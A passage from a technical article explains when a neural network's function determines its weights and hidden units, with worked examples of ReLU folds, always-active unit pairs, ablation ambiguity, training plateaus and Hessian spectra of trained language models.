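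Units in later layers have folds that bend. For example, if the first layer has units $h_1=[x_1]_+$ and $h_2=[x_2]_+$, their folds are the two coordinate axes. A second-layer unit $g=[h_1+h_2-1]_+$ then has its fold where $h_1+h_2=1$. When both inputs are positive, this is the slanted line $x_1+x_2=1$. When $x_1$ is negative, $h_1$ is zero and the fold is the horizontal line $x_2=1$. Similarly, when $x_2$ is negative, the fold is the vertical line $x_1=1$. The fold bends at (0, 1) and (1, 0), where it crosses the first-layer folds.

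A fold bends only where it crosses the fold of a unit in an earlier layer, so the bends show which unit comes first. They also show the weights. The direction perpendicular to the fold of $g$ is (0, 1) to the left of the vertical axis and (1, 1) to the right. The difference, (1, 0), is what $h_1$ contributes to $g$. In 2020 David Rolnick and Konrad Kording used this idea to build an algorithm that recovers a network's architecture, weights and biases, up to permutation and scaling, by querying it at chosen inputs.

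Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick restate the method's conditions. The fold of every unit must cross the folds of all units in the neighbouring layers, and near these crossings the slope of the output must change across every fold. The example above fails the second condition. The vertical axis is the fold of $h_1$, but below $x_2=1$ the unit $g$ is off on both sides of the axis, so the output is zero on both sides and its slope does not change.

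Even a visible fold does not show on which side its unit is active. Since $[-z]_+=[z]_+-z$, turning a unit round changes the function by a linear term, which usually gives it away. But the linear terms from several units can cancel. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, credit Pranavkrishnan Ramakrishnan with an example of this kind. A simple one is a ramp that climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1:

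$$[x]_+-[x-1]_+\;=\;[-x]_+-[1-x]_++1.$$

The two units on the left are active when $x$ is above 0 and 1 respectively, and those on the right when $x$ is below 0 and 1. The ramp has two folds, so neither version can lose a unit, but a description of when the units respond in one version is reversed in the other. This ambiguity produces no extra flat direction, because small steps that preserve the function cannot lead from one version to the other. Random weights have probability zero of cancelling exactly in this way, but a network with one hidden layer needs this cancellation to represent every one-input function that levels off at both ends, as the ramp does.

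Two ReLU units with the same fold can trade output weight, as tanh twins can, only if they are also active on the same side. If they are active on opposite sides, they cannot, because $[z]_++[-z]_+=|z|$ and the slope on each side fixes one of the output weights. Stock and Gribonval prove that a ReLU network with one hidden layer is identifiable if it is irreducible and has no twins. They also find that even when twins are present, parameters can be locally identifiable, meaning that no nearby setting computes the same function except by rescaling. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres, 2023) summarises the same work as showing that twins always prevent local identifiability. The two statements may differ only in what they count as a twin.

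### What uniqueness means in these theorems

Also in 2020, Mary Phuong and Christoph Lampert proved that every architecture whose layers never get wider from input to output has at least one parameter setting that is identifiable among generic settings. Almost all settings are generic, meaning that they have no exact coincidences, such as three folds that meet at one point or weights whose products cancel.

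Grillo and Montúfar point out that these theorems promise less than full identifiability. Rolnick and Kording's argument excludes a second network with the same function only if that network also meets their conditions on folds. Phuong and Lampert exclude a second generic network. Neither result rules out a network with exact coincidences among its weights, and such networks can be quite different inside. Consider

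$$f(x)=\min\{0,\ \max\{x_2-x_1+1,\ -x_2\}\},$$

which has three folds that meet at (1, 0). Grillo and Montúfar write down three networks that compute it. Each of them produces a different one of the three folds in its first hidden layer and the other two in its second. So someone who inspected these networks would give three different accounts of which boundary the network detects first. Two of them have four hidden units and the third has only three, which means that surplus units explain part of the freedom.

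In practice, an analyst can usually compare two networks only on some region of inputs. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues give conditions under which agreement on such a region forces the parameters to match, up to permutation and scaling. They are partly motivated by interpretation, since a reading of a layer means more if the function allows only one such layer. Near-agreement shows much less, because two deep networks can compute almost the same function without having similar weights. Nearly identical tanh units can have weights that grow without limit while the function shrinks to zero. The paper recalls that the same can happen at any depth, whichever equivalent parameters one chooses, if the first hidden layer has at least three units.

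### Identifiable settings exist, but how many?

Grillo and Montúfar's main theorem, from May 2026, covers every fully connected ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer. Each of these architectures has an open set of parameter settings that are identifiable among all settings, not just generic ones. The architecture's largest functional dimension is therefore exactly the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units, and at these settings every flat direction comes from scaling.

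Grillo and Montúfar prove this by building a suitable network layer by layer. The folds of the first layer are nearly parallel and cross a chosen region of inputs without meeting inside it. In the next layer, one unit has a fold that crosses all of the first layer's folds, and the other units have slightly tilted copies of it. The construction then repeats inside one of the resulting pieces. The active side of each fold is chosen so that at least one unit in every layer is on for every input in the region, which stops later layers from hiding earlier folds. The construction still works after small changes to all the parameters, so it gives an open set of parameters. To rule out non-generic networks that compute the same functions, Grillo and Montúfar show that the functions of non-generic networks fill fewer dimensions than the functions from this open set and therefore cannot cover them.

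Grigsby and colleagues had already published a proof for architectures whose hidden layers are all at least as wide as the input. According to Grillo and Montúfar, that construction does not seem to guarantee that the crossings stay visible. They give an example of a network with three hidden layers of two units each, in which the third layer switches off near a crossing and hides it. Their own theorem covers these architectures as long as there are at least two inputs. It does not cover architectures that have a layer with a single unit, and they conjecture that some of these have no identifiable settings.

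The word "most" in the title of Grillo and Montúfar's paper refers to architectures. An open set contains a small ball around each of its points, so randomly drawn parameters have some chance of landing in it, but that chance could be 99% or one in a billion. Non-identifiable settings can also fill an open set. For example, a unit beyond the first hidden layer receives only activations that are zero or positive, so if its weights and bias are all negative, it never turns on, and small changes to them don't affect the network's output. Grillo and Montúfar list the volume of the identifiable set among their open questions.

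Grigsby and colleagues have the best evidence on this so far, although it comes from small, untrained networks with random weights. They drew 5,000 parameter settings for each architecture, computed the gradient of the single output at many random inputs, and used the rank of the resulting matrix to estimate the functional dimension. The table shows the share of settings that reached the maximum in networks whose input dimension equalled the width of the hidden layers.

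| Hidden layers | Width 5 | Width 10 | Width 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 48% | 66% |
| 5 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

Depth makes full dimension much rarer. In deeper networks the activations of individual units vary more, which makes it more likely that a unit never turns on or that a later layer erases differences created by earlier ones. Width seems to help, but only if the number of inputs grows with it. When Grigsby and colleagues kept the inputs at five and widened only the hidden layers, the share of networks with full dimension fell slightly. They suggest that folds are more likely to cross in a space with more dimensions, where a bent fold has to curve away in every direction to avoid another.

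These percentages don't quite measure identifiability. A setting with full dimension has no flat directions beyond scaling, but a separate setting could still compute the same function, as with the ramp. A shortfall also doesn't show that a unit is surplus. Units that never turn on are surplus, but they explain only some of the shortfalls. In the networks of width five, a unit beyond the first hidden layer has a 1 in 64 chance of drawing only negative weights and a negative bias, in which case it never turns on. Networks with three hidden layers have ten units beyond the first layer, so about 15% of these networks should contain at least one that never turns on, but 75% fell short of full dimension.

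Grigsby and colleagues describe other mechanisms that need no surplus unit. Two units in neighbouring layers may never be active together, in which case the weight between them is free to vary. Suppose the first layer contains $p=[x]_+$ and $q=[-x]_+$, and a unit in the next layer computes

$$g=[q+wp-1]_+,\qquad w\le0.$$

When $x$ is positive, $q$ is zero and $g$ is off whatever the value of $w$. When $x$ is negative, $p$ is zero, so $w$ has no effect. A network with $w=-1000$ therefore computes the same function as one with $w=0$, although judging by the weights, $p$ strongly suppresses $g$ in the first. Ablation does not reliably show whether $p$ suppresses $g$. Setting $p$ to zero has no effect on $g$ in either network. The effect of setting $p$ to its average depends on $w$, which the function does not determine. This ablation has no effect on $g$ if $w=0$, but if $w=-1000$ it turns $g$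 off on all but extreme inputs.

A similar freedom arises if the activations that reach a later unit always satisfy a linear relation while that unit is on. For example, if one earlier unit's activation is always twice another's whenever the later unit is on, weight can move between the two without any effect. Grigsby and colleagues suspect that many of the shortfalls they measure are caused by this mechanism or by later layers erasing earlier differences. In several architectures the shortfalls clustered at multiples of the layer width, whereas a unit that never turns on should reduce the dimension by twice the width, and a pair of units that are never active together should reduce it by only one.

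### Minimal networks whose units are not determined

If the parameters of a ReLU or tanh network are identifiable, no unit is surplus. The converse holds for one layer of tanh units, but Grillo and Montúfar prove that it fails for deep ReLU networks. Their counterexample uses units that are always active. If a unit beyond the first hidden layer has only positive weights and a positive bias, its weighted sum is always positive, because the activations it receives cannot be negative. The ReLU then passes the sum on unchanged, so the unit is linear.

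Two such units are enough to make readings ambiguous. Imagine an image classifier in which an earlier unit $h_1$ responds to fur and another, $h_2$, to wheels. The next layer contains

$$u=3h_1+h_2+1,\qquad v=h_1+3h_2+1,$$

and the network has two outputs, a score for animals equal to $u$ and a score for vehicles equal to $v$. Now replace the pair with

$$u'=u+v=4h_1+4h_2+2,\qquad v'=u+2v=5h_1+7h_2+3.$$

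All the weights and biases are still positive, so the new units are always active too. The outputs stay the same if the animal score is $2u'-v'$ and the vehicle score is $v'-u'$. For a picture with $h_1=1$ and $h_2=0$, the first network has $u=4$ and $v=2$. The second has $u'=6$ and $v'=8$, which again gives scores of 4 and 2.

In the first network, $u$ responds mainly to fur, and ablating it removes the animal score but leaves the vehicle score unchanged. In the second, $u'$ responds equally to fur and wheels, and ablating it lowers the animal score by $2u'$ and raises the vehicle score by $u'$. An analyst would probably call $u$ a fur unit with some noise and $u'$ polysemantic, yet no experiment on inputs and outputs could distinguish the two networks.

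Both units in the pair are needed. If the layer had only one unit, it would output a single number, and the two scores could only trace a curve as the picture varied. Here the scores fill a region of the plane, provided that $h_1$ and $h_2$ vary independently. One could skip this layer and connect $h_1$ and $h_2$ directly to the outputs, but in Grillo and Montúfar's construction the layer also contains at least two units that switch on and off, which make the layer nonlinear. They call a network "minimal" if no network of the same depth with narrower layers computes the same function.

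To count the alternatives, collect the incoming weights and biases of the pair in a matrix $W$ and the outgoing weights in a matrix $V$. The pair affects the outputs only through the product $VW$, and

$$VW=(VM^{-1})(MW)$$

for any invertible two-by-two matrix $M$. In the example,

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad M^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Any $M$ works as long as the entries of $MW$ stay positive. $M$ has four free entries, and two of these degrees of freedom only rescale the two units. The other two give a two-dimensional family of networks that differ by more than a trivial symmetry, so the Fisher information matrix has two extra flat directions.

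Grillo and Montúfar then show by counting dimensions that most of these networks are minimal. Because of the two extra flat directions, the set of functions built with an always-active pair has two fewer dimensions than the architecture allows. Removing a unit from any layer lowers the dimension by at least three, since all of its incoming and outgoing weights go with it. The functions of smaller networks therefore have too few dimensions to cover the whole family. The theorem holds for architectures with at least two hidden layers, at least two units in every layer (including inputs and outputs), and at least four in the last hidden layer. The parameter settings it describes form an open set, so they keep these properties under any sufficiently small change to the weights. The same architectures also have open sets of identifiable settings, so whether the function determines the units can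 depend on where in parameter space training ends.

The proof does not establish how common always-active units are in trained networks. It requires the units to be on for every possible input, which is more than an analyst would need. If two units are on for every input in a data set, one can mix them in the same way without changing any prediction on that data.

An always-active unit can also make its neighbours ambiguous. Suppose $h$ is an activation from the previous layer, so that $h\ge0$, and let $u=h+1$. Then

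$$[h-2]_++u=[2-h]_++2u-3.$$

This exchange replaces a unit that detects large values of $h$ with one that detects small values, while $u$ and the intercept make up the difference. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) uses exchanges like this one to describe the full fibre of generic parameters for a class of networks with two hidden layers. The description leads to a polynomial-time algorithm for deciding whether two parameter settings compute the same function.

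They also construct networks in which every pair of consecutive layers is identifiable by itself but the whole network is not. An analyst who checked such a network two layers at a time could therefore miss the ambiguity. But they prove a more reassuring result about the first layer of generic networks with two hidden layers, at least two inputs and at least two units in the first hidden layer. If some second-layer unit is active somewhere on the fold of a first-layer unit, then every generic network of the same architecture that computes the same function has a first-layer unit with exactly that fold. In such cases the function determines the first-layer unit's boundary, even if it does not determine the later units.

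### Smooth activation functions and transformers

Much of the trouble so far arises because a ReLU is exactly linear on either side of its fold, and depth alone does not cause it. In 1994 Charles Fefferman proved that two deep tanh networks that compute the same function and satisfy a few generic conditions have the same architecture and the same parameters, up to permutations and sign reversals. Networks with polynomial activation functions also behave more uniformly than ReLU networks. Grillo and Montúfar note that if one generic parameter setting of such a network is identifiable, all generic settings are, and that a high enough polynomial degree ensures that they are.

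These results do not establish when the Fisher information matrix is nonsingular, which is a separate question. For example, the model $f(x)=\theta^3x$ determines $\theta$, but its derivative with respect to $\theta$ is $3\theta^2x$, which vanishes at $\theta=0$ and makes the matrix singular there. Fukumizu's theorem answers the question for smooth networks with one hidden layer, although Chatterjee and Sudijono describe it as a theorem about deep networks. A condition of similar generality for deep networks still seems to be missing. For deep ReLU networks, the closest substitute concerns local identifiability. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues report that Stock and Gribonval found a necessary and sufficient condition for a finite set of inputs to determine the parameters locally, up to scaling. That condition is abstract, but later work supplied one that can be tested numerically.

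Less is known about transformers, the networks behind large language models. They alternate layers of hidden units with attention layers, which move information between positions in a text. Grillo and Montúfar mention work by Hoang Tran and colleagues from 2025 as part of a recent start on classifying transformer symmetries. One symmetry is easy to derive. An attention head compares two positions, with vectors $x$ and $y$, by means of the score

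$$(W_Qx)\cdot(W_Ky)=x^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_K\,y.$$

Replacing $W_Q$ with $MW_Q$ and $W_K$ with $(M^{-1})^{\top}W_K$ leaves every score unchanged, for any invertible matrix $M$. The always-active pair has the same freedom, but here the architecture guarantees it at every parameter setting. If $W_Qx$ has 64 coordinates, $M$ has 4,096 entries, and this freedom alone generally gives the head 4,096 flat directions. Some models rotate these vectors to encode positions, which restricts the choice of $M$. In a head without such rotations, the function cannot determine what a single coordinate of $W_Qx$ means, though it can determine what the score means.

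Mixing two hidden units of a transformer, by contrast, would normally change the output, because the activation function acts on each unit separately. But hidden units still have scaling symmetries, even when the activation function is smooth. In Llama 3.1 8B, the model in which Arora and colleagues traced the circuit for verb agreement, each hidden unit applies a smooth function to one weighted sum and multiplies the result by a second weighted sum. Multiplying the second sum's weights by any nonzero number and dividing the unit's outgoing weights by the same number leaves the output unchanged. So each hidden unit adds a flat direction here too, and since the number can be negative, the sign of a unit's activation is only a convention, as it is for tanh units.

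## Flat directions in training and in measured curvature

Flat directions influence which hidden units a network ends up with, because training slows down where the predictions barely respond to the parameters. Most directions measured in trained networks are also nearly flat. Much of this flatness has causes other than redundant units, so it does not show that most units are redundant.

### How a surplus unit slows training

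Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the error fastest. It stops at a critical point, where every derivative of the error is zero. Fukumizu and Amari showed that a critical point of a small network becomes a line of critical points when the network gains a unit.

Take a unit with output weight $v$ and incoming weights $u$ (including the bias), and replace it with two copies that have output weights $sv$ and $(1-s)v$. The function stays the same for every $s$. Let $r(x)$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the output on example $x$. At the small network's critical point,

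$$\sum_x r(x)\,\phi(u\cdot x)=0,\qquad v\sum_x r(x)\,\phi'(u\cdot x)\,x=0.$$

The first sum is the derivative with respect to either copy's output weight. The derivatives with respect to the copies' incoming weights are $s$ and $1-s$ times the second expression. All of them are zero, so every value of $s$ gives a critical point.

To see whether training can leave this line, pull the copies apart by giving them incoming weights $u+(1-s)\delta$ and $u-s\delta$. The first-order effects on the output cancel, and the error changes by about

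$$\tfrac12\,s(1-s)\,\delta^{\top}A\,\delta,\qquad A=v\sum_x r(x)\,\phi''(u\cdot x)\,x\,x^{\top}.$$

Suppose the small network is at a local minimum with positive curvature in every direction. If $A$ is positive definite, every point with $0<s<1$ is a local minimum of the larger network, and the other points on the line are saddle points, where the loss decreases in some direction. If $A$ is negative definite, the minima are the points with $s<0$ or $s>1$. If $A$ has eigenvalues of both signs, every point on the line is a saddle. So two settings that compute the same function can differ in whether training can improve on them, depending only on how the twins share their output weight. The result on minima covers networks with a single output.

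A line that is part minima and part saddles can stall training for a long time. The parameters settle on the minima and, because each update uses only one example, drift randomly along them until they reach the saddles and escape. The error hardly changes during this drift, so the training curve has a plateau.

Fukumizu and Amari checked both claims by simulation. They first fitted one logistic unit to data that required two, then split it into equal copies. All of the million nearby settings they tried had a higher error. In a second experiment, they started a network of three tanh units close to such a minimum, although the target function required all three. The error stayed almost level for about 50,000 passes through the 100 examples and then fell steeply. During the plateau, two units had nearly the same incoming weights, which separated abruptly when the plateau ended. Because Fukumizu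 and Amari chose the starting point, the experiment shows what happens near the line but not how often training reaches it. For many other data sets and starting points, $A$ had eigenvalues of both signs.

Training from ordinary starting points can also make two hidden units nearly identical. *Singularities Affect Dynamics of Learning in Neuromanifolds* (Amari, Park and Ozeki, 2006) describes an experiment by Inoue and colleagues in which two hidden units first approached the best single unit for the task, stayed close together for a while and then moved apart. Someone who interpreted the units during this plateau would have found near-duplicates, even though the units later responded differently. When one unit is enough for the task, nothing drives the two apart. The paper reports an analysis of this case in which training tends towards a setting where one of the two output weights is zero.

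Their own simulations used simpler models. One was a single hidden unit whose incoming weights had a fixed length, so training could change only their direction and the output weight. The direction affects the output in proportion to the output weight, so training changes it slowly when the output weight is small. When the direction started 150 degrees off, training first drove the output weight towards zero and then took a long time to correct the direction. This plateau disappeared when they used the natural gradient, which multiplies each step by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix and so takes larger steps where the predictions respond weakly to changes in the parameters.

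Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, may have a similar effect. Orhan and Pitkow argued in *Skip Connections Eliminate Singularities* (2018) that this partly explains why skip connections make very deep networks trainable. Suppose two hidden units have the same incoming weights, but each also passes on a different activation from the layer before, so that their outputs are $\phi(w\cdot h)+h_1$ and $\phi(w\cdot h)+h_2$. Shifting an amount $t$ of output weight from the second to the first now changes their weighted sum by $t(h_1-h_2)$, so this direction is no longer flat.

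This does not prevent redundancy among the hidden units that researchers interpret in language models. In a transformer, the skip connection goes around the whole hidden layer, so the block computes $x+V\phi(Wx)$. Two units with the same row in $W$ still have identical activations, and shifting weight from one unit's column of $V$ to the other's does not change the output.

### Why ordinary tests miscount units

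If training can leave surplus units in place, we could try to detect them statistically. The standard method is to fit a smaller and a larger model to the same data and double the gain in log-likelihood, which gives the likelihood ratio statistic. If the smaller model is correct and the usual conditions hold, this statistic approaches a chi-square distribution as the data grow. An extra unit in a network with one input adds three parameters, so the statistic should exceed 7.8 in only 5% of samples.

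Fukumizu proved in *Likelihood Ratio of Unidentifiable Models and Multilayer Neural Networks* that this fails for tanh networks with one input and one output. If the larger network has even one more unit than the true function needs, the probability that the gain exceeds any fixed bound approaches 1 as the sample grows. With enough data, a test with a threshold of 7.8 will almost always report an unneeded unit.

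The reason is that a surplus unit can have any incoming weights when its output weight is near zero, and each choice gives a different curve with which to fit the noise. For one fixed curve, the gain behaves like half the square of a standard normal variable, which is usually small. But the maximum of $m$ independent standard normal variables is about $\sqrt{2\log m}$, so the best of $m$ unrelated curves gains about $\log m$. Two surplus tanh units can form a narrow bump, and bumps over separate intervals fit the noise independently. Fukumizu shows that the number of usable intervals grows like a power of the sample size $n$, so with at least two surplus units the gain can reach the order of $\log n$.

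This growth may also undermine the Bayesian information criterion, whose penalty for each parameter also grows like $\log n$, so it is not obvious which term is larger. Rynkiewicz's proof that such criteria find the right number of units avoids the problem by keeping the parameters within fixed bounds, which rules out the units of unlimited steepness in Fukumizu's argument. Amari and colleagues point out that the Akaike information criterion also loses its usual justification when the Fisher information matrix is singular.

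### Spectra of trained networks

For large networks, researchers have mostly measured curvature directly. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions in parameter space, and the list of them is its spectrum. For a network with one output $f$, the Hessian over $n$ examples is

$$H=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i''\,\nabla f_i\nabla f_i^{\top}+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i'\,\nabla^2f_i.$$

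For the usual losses, the first term is the Fisher information matrix computed on those examples, up to a constant factor. The second term is often small after training, because the errors $\ell_i'$ are small or average out. In that case, the predictions barely change along any direction in which the loss has almost no curvature.

Sagun (2016), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, reported that the spectrum has two parts, a bulk of eigenvalues near zero and a few large ones. As the network grew, the large eigenvalues stayed the same and the bulk concentrated more sharply around zero. Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, computed exact spectra for networks with about 5,000 parameters. They trained ReLU networks to sort points into 2 to 50 clusters and found about as many large eigenvalues as clusters. However,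 the count depended on the rule for deciding which eigenvalues were large. In tanh networks, the rule based on the widest gap gave only two or three, even with 20 clusters.

These networks were tiny. *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018) points out that image classifiers of the time had tens or hundreds of millions of parameters, and that it was unclear whether they would show the same pattern.

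*Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks* (Karakida, Akaho and Amari, 2018) derives the mean, variance and maximum of the Fisher matrix's eigenvalues for wide networks with random weights. If the width is proportional to $M$, the number of parameters grows like $M^2$, but the sum of the eigenvalues grows only like $M$, so their mean is of order $1/M$. No eigenvalue is negative, so at most about a constant times $M/k$ of them can exceed a threshold $k$. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of parameters but only doubles this bound. The largest eigenvalue grows in proportion to $M$. The derivation treats the weights used in the forward and backward passes as independent, which is not strictly true, but simulations of 100 random networks agreed with the results.

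This matters for interpretation because random networks don't have twin units. A tanh network with one hidden layer and random weights is irreducible with probability 1, so by Fukumizu's theorem its Fisher information matrix is nonsingular when the inputs cover the whole space. Yet nearly all its eigenvalues are close to zero. We should therefore expect a wide network to have mostly near-zero eigenvalues, whether or not it has redundant units.

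The newest measurements include language models. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) computes the full Hessian of a small GPT trained on Shakespeare for a simplified task, replacing each character with its neighbour in the alphabet. The largest eigenvalue was about 217, and most were near zero.

Computing every eigenvalue is impossible for a large model, since the Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has $10^{18}$ entries. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, avoid writing it down. They move the parameters slightly forwards and backwards along a direction $v$ and compare the gradients:

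$$Hv\approx\frac{\nabla L(\theta+\varepsilon v)-\nabla L(\theta-\varepsilon v)}{2\varepsilon}.$$

A series of such products, starting from a random $v$, gives a rough picture of the spectrum. Granziol and Juarev applied the method to models with up to 120 billion parameters, including OpenAI's open-weight model of that size. They call the plot for that model only indicative. The plot used ten steps, which give at most ten points on the spectrum, too few to count billions of nearly flat directions. The result also depends on the step size $\varepsilon$. For a model with 160 million parameters, isolated large eigenvalues appeared when $\varepsilon$ was between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-3}$, but at $10^{-5}$ or $10^{-2}$ the result looked like the spectrum of a random matrix.

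Their most useful finding for interpretation is that layers can't be treated separately. Many methods assume that the Hessian entries linking parameters in different layers are zero. In a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, dropping those entries gave an average relative error of 94% in Hessian-vector products $Hv$. Dropping them can also hide flat directions. For example, rescaling a ReLU unit changes weights in two layers, and an analysis of one layer at a time would find curvature in each change but miss that the two changes cancel.

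*Importance-Guided Basis Selection for Low-Rank Decomposition of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that curvature in a version of Llama 2-7B falls off roughly as a power law. This result supports only limited conclusions, because the paper splits each weight matrix into components using a standard factorisation, measures curvature only with respect to the sizes of those components, and sets all curvature terms between layers to zero.

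### Flatness that involves no redundant unit

**Too few examples.** A matrix averaged over a data set can't have a higher rank than the data allow. Take a classifier with 1,000,000 parameters, 10,000 examples and 10 classes. It computes ten scores, or logits, and turns them into probabilities $p$ with the softmax function. If $J_i$ is the matrix of derivatives of the logits on example $i$, the Fisher information matrix over these examples is

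$$F=\frac1{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}J_i^{\top}\big(\mathrm{diag}(p_i)-p_ip_i^{\top}\big)J_i.$$

The matrix in brackets has rank at most 9, because adding the same number to all ten logits leaves the probabilities unchanged. Each example therefore contributes at most 9 to the rank, and the total rank is at most 90,000. So at least 910,000 directions are flat, even if every unit in the network is indispensable. Moving along one of them may still change the predictions on other inputs.

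The same count implies much less for language models, which choose among tens of thousands of tokens at each position. With a vocabulary of 50,001 tokens, each position can add up to 50,000 to the rank. For a model with a billion parameters, the bound reaches the number of parameters after 20,000 positions and no longer guarantees any flat directions. Flatness measured over a large body of text must have another explanation.

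**Scaling and normalisation.** Every ReLU unit contributes a flat direction through rescaling, whether or not it is redundant. Normalisation layers, which shift and rescale activations to a standard mean and spread, add more. Suppose such a layer directly follows a weight matrix $W$ and nothing else uses $Wx$. Multiplying $W$ by a positive constant then leaves the network's output unchanged, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the layer subtracts the mean over units, adding the same vector $u$ to every row of $W$ also has no effect, because it adds $u\cdot x$ to every unit's weighted sum and the subtraction removes it. With 1,000 inputs, this gives another 1,000 flat directions. A single unit's weighted sum therefore has no fixed meaning before normalisation, although its value relative to the other units does.

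With two classes, the Fisher matrix weights each example by $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when the network is undecided and about 0.001 when it assigns a probability of 0.999 to one class. Training that makes the network more confident can therefore shrink the matrix by a factor of about 250 while the units continue to respond to the same things. The directions do not become exactly flat, but a measurement with limited precision may not distinguish them from directions that are. Removing a unit can reverse a confident prediction even when the unit's curvature is tiny, because curvature measures only the effect of small changes.

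**Low-dimensional data.** If 100 pixels are black in every training image, the weights from those pixels don't affect the training loss. A first layer of 30 units then has 3,000 flat directions. More generally, if the inputs fill only $r$ of $d$ dimensions, each first-layer unit has at least $d-r$ flat directions. Changing these weights doesn't affect a response reading based on the training images. But the weights will influence the unit on an image where those pixels aren't black, and the training data don't determine how the unit will respond.

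Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, which reuses Sagun's title, argues that the number of examples can't be the main explanation for the bulk of eigenvalues near zero. The bulk remains when there are far more examples than parameters, and even when the loss is averaged over the entire input distribution. Arjevani traces it to symmetries. In a nearby, more symmetric version of the problem, symmetry forces many eigenvalues to be zero or equal, and breaking it slightly leaves the observed clusters.

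One of Arjevani's examples is small enough to account for every flat direction. The task is to separate two clusters of points centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of two ReLU units each, two outputs and no biases, which makes 12 weights. In the solutions that training usually found, the first layer computes $h_1=[x_1+x_2]_+$ and $h_2=[-x_1-x_2]_+$, and the second computes

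$$u_1=[h_1-a\,h_2]_+,\qquad u_2=[h_2-b\,h_1]_+.$$

The logits are $u_2-u_1$ and $u_1-u_2$. Neither layer could manage with one unit, because the difference between the logits has to keep rising with $x_1+x_2$ and a single ReLU is constant on half of its range. Yet 8 of the 12 directions are flat:

- Four rescale one of the hidden units.
- Two add a multiple of $u_1$ or $u_2$ to both logits, which does not affect the probabilities.
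- Two change $a$ or $b$, which have no effect as long as they are positive, because $h_1$ and $h_2$ are never active together.

None of the eight directions changes a hidden unit's response except in scale. The second group does affect causal interpretations. The measured effect of $u_1$ on the first logit depends on an arbitrary choice, but its effect on the difference between the logits is well defined.

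Surplus units do produce flatness in some of Arjevani's other networks. One has ten inputs, two hidden layers of ten units and a single output, with 231 parameters. If all the weights and biases into the second hidden layer are positive, that layer is always active and therefore linear, so two units could replace its ten. The loss then has no curvature in at least 90 directions. Changing the activation function to GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, gives these directions curvature.

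### The learning coefficient

Counting flat directions also ignores how flat they are. In the two-unit tanh network with identical twins, for example, one flat direction preserves the function exactly and the other changes it at second order, but the Fisher matrix is zero along both. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory has a measure that distinguishes them.

Watanabe and Amari, in *The Effect of Singularities in a Learning Machine*, relate this measure, the learning coefficient $\lambda$, to prediction error. If one averages predictions over all plausible parameters, the expected error beyond unavoidable noise is about $\lambda/n$ after $n$ examples. In a model with $d$ parameters, $\lambda=d/2$ if the Fisher matrix is nonsingular, but $\lambda$ can be smaller if the matrix is singular.

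An equivalent definition uses volume. Consider the parameters near an optimum whose expected loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, their volume falls like $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$, apart from logarithmic factors. If the loss rises like $t^2$ along some direction, the allowed range of $t$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/2}$, so that direction contributes ½. If the loss rises like $t^4$, the direction contributes ¼, and if it doesn't rise at all, 0. The twins have four parameters: two ordinary directions, one in which the function changes at second order and the loss therefore at fourth order, and one that is exactly flat. This gives

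$$\lambda=\tfrac12+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+0=\tfrac54,$$

compared with 2 for two clearly different units.

The true function is rarely exactly at a singular point, so Watanabe and Amari studied what happens nearby. Their model multiplies one output weight by $N$ other weights, and the true function's distance from the singular point shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of examples. When the distance was zero, the error was the same as for a model with one parameter, whatever the value of $N$. As the distance grew, the error approached that of an ordinary model with $N$ parameters. For $N$ of 4, 5 or 6, the error stayed below that level, but for $N$ of 2 or 3 it rose above it at some distances. Whether a unit is statistically close to redundant therefore depends on the amount of data. With four times as many examples, a contribution half as large is equally easy to detect.

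Exact calculation is out of reach for a transformer, so researchers estimate the coefficient by sampling. In a method that Lau and colleagues proposed in 2023, random steps explore the parameters around a trained network $\theta^*$, while the loss and an added penalty keep them close to it. The estimate is

$$\hat\lambda=\frac{n}{\log n}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[L_n(\theta)\big]-L_n(\theta^*)\Big),$$

where $L_n$ is the average loss on $n$ examples and the expectation is over the sampled parameters. The loss rises less during this exploration if the surroundings are flatter. The result depends on the size of the steps and the strength of the penalty, so it is safer to compare estimates made with the same settings than to take one at face value. Hoogland and colleagues (2024) tracked the estimate while training small transformers and used it to divide training into stages.

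The coefficient is a single number for the whole network, so it doesn't show which units are redundant. In 2024, Wang and colleagues restricted the sampling to the weights of one component at a time, for the attention heads of a small transformer. For a single hidden unit, this would detect some kinds of redundancy and miss others. If a tanh unit with one incoming weight and one output weight is idle, only the output weight affects the loss near that setting, and the restricted coefficient is ½. If the unit is one of a pair of twins and the other twin stays fixed, both of its weights matter and the coefficient is 1, the same as for a unit without a twin. The duplication shows up only if the sampling varies both twins together, so an analyst who doesn't know which units are twins would have to try many pairs.

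### Using flatness to choose better parts

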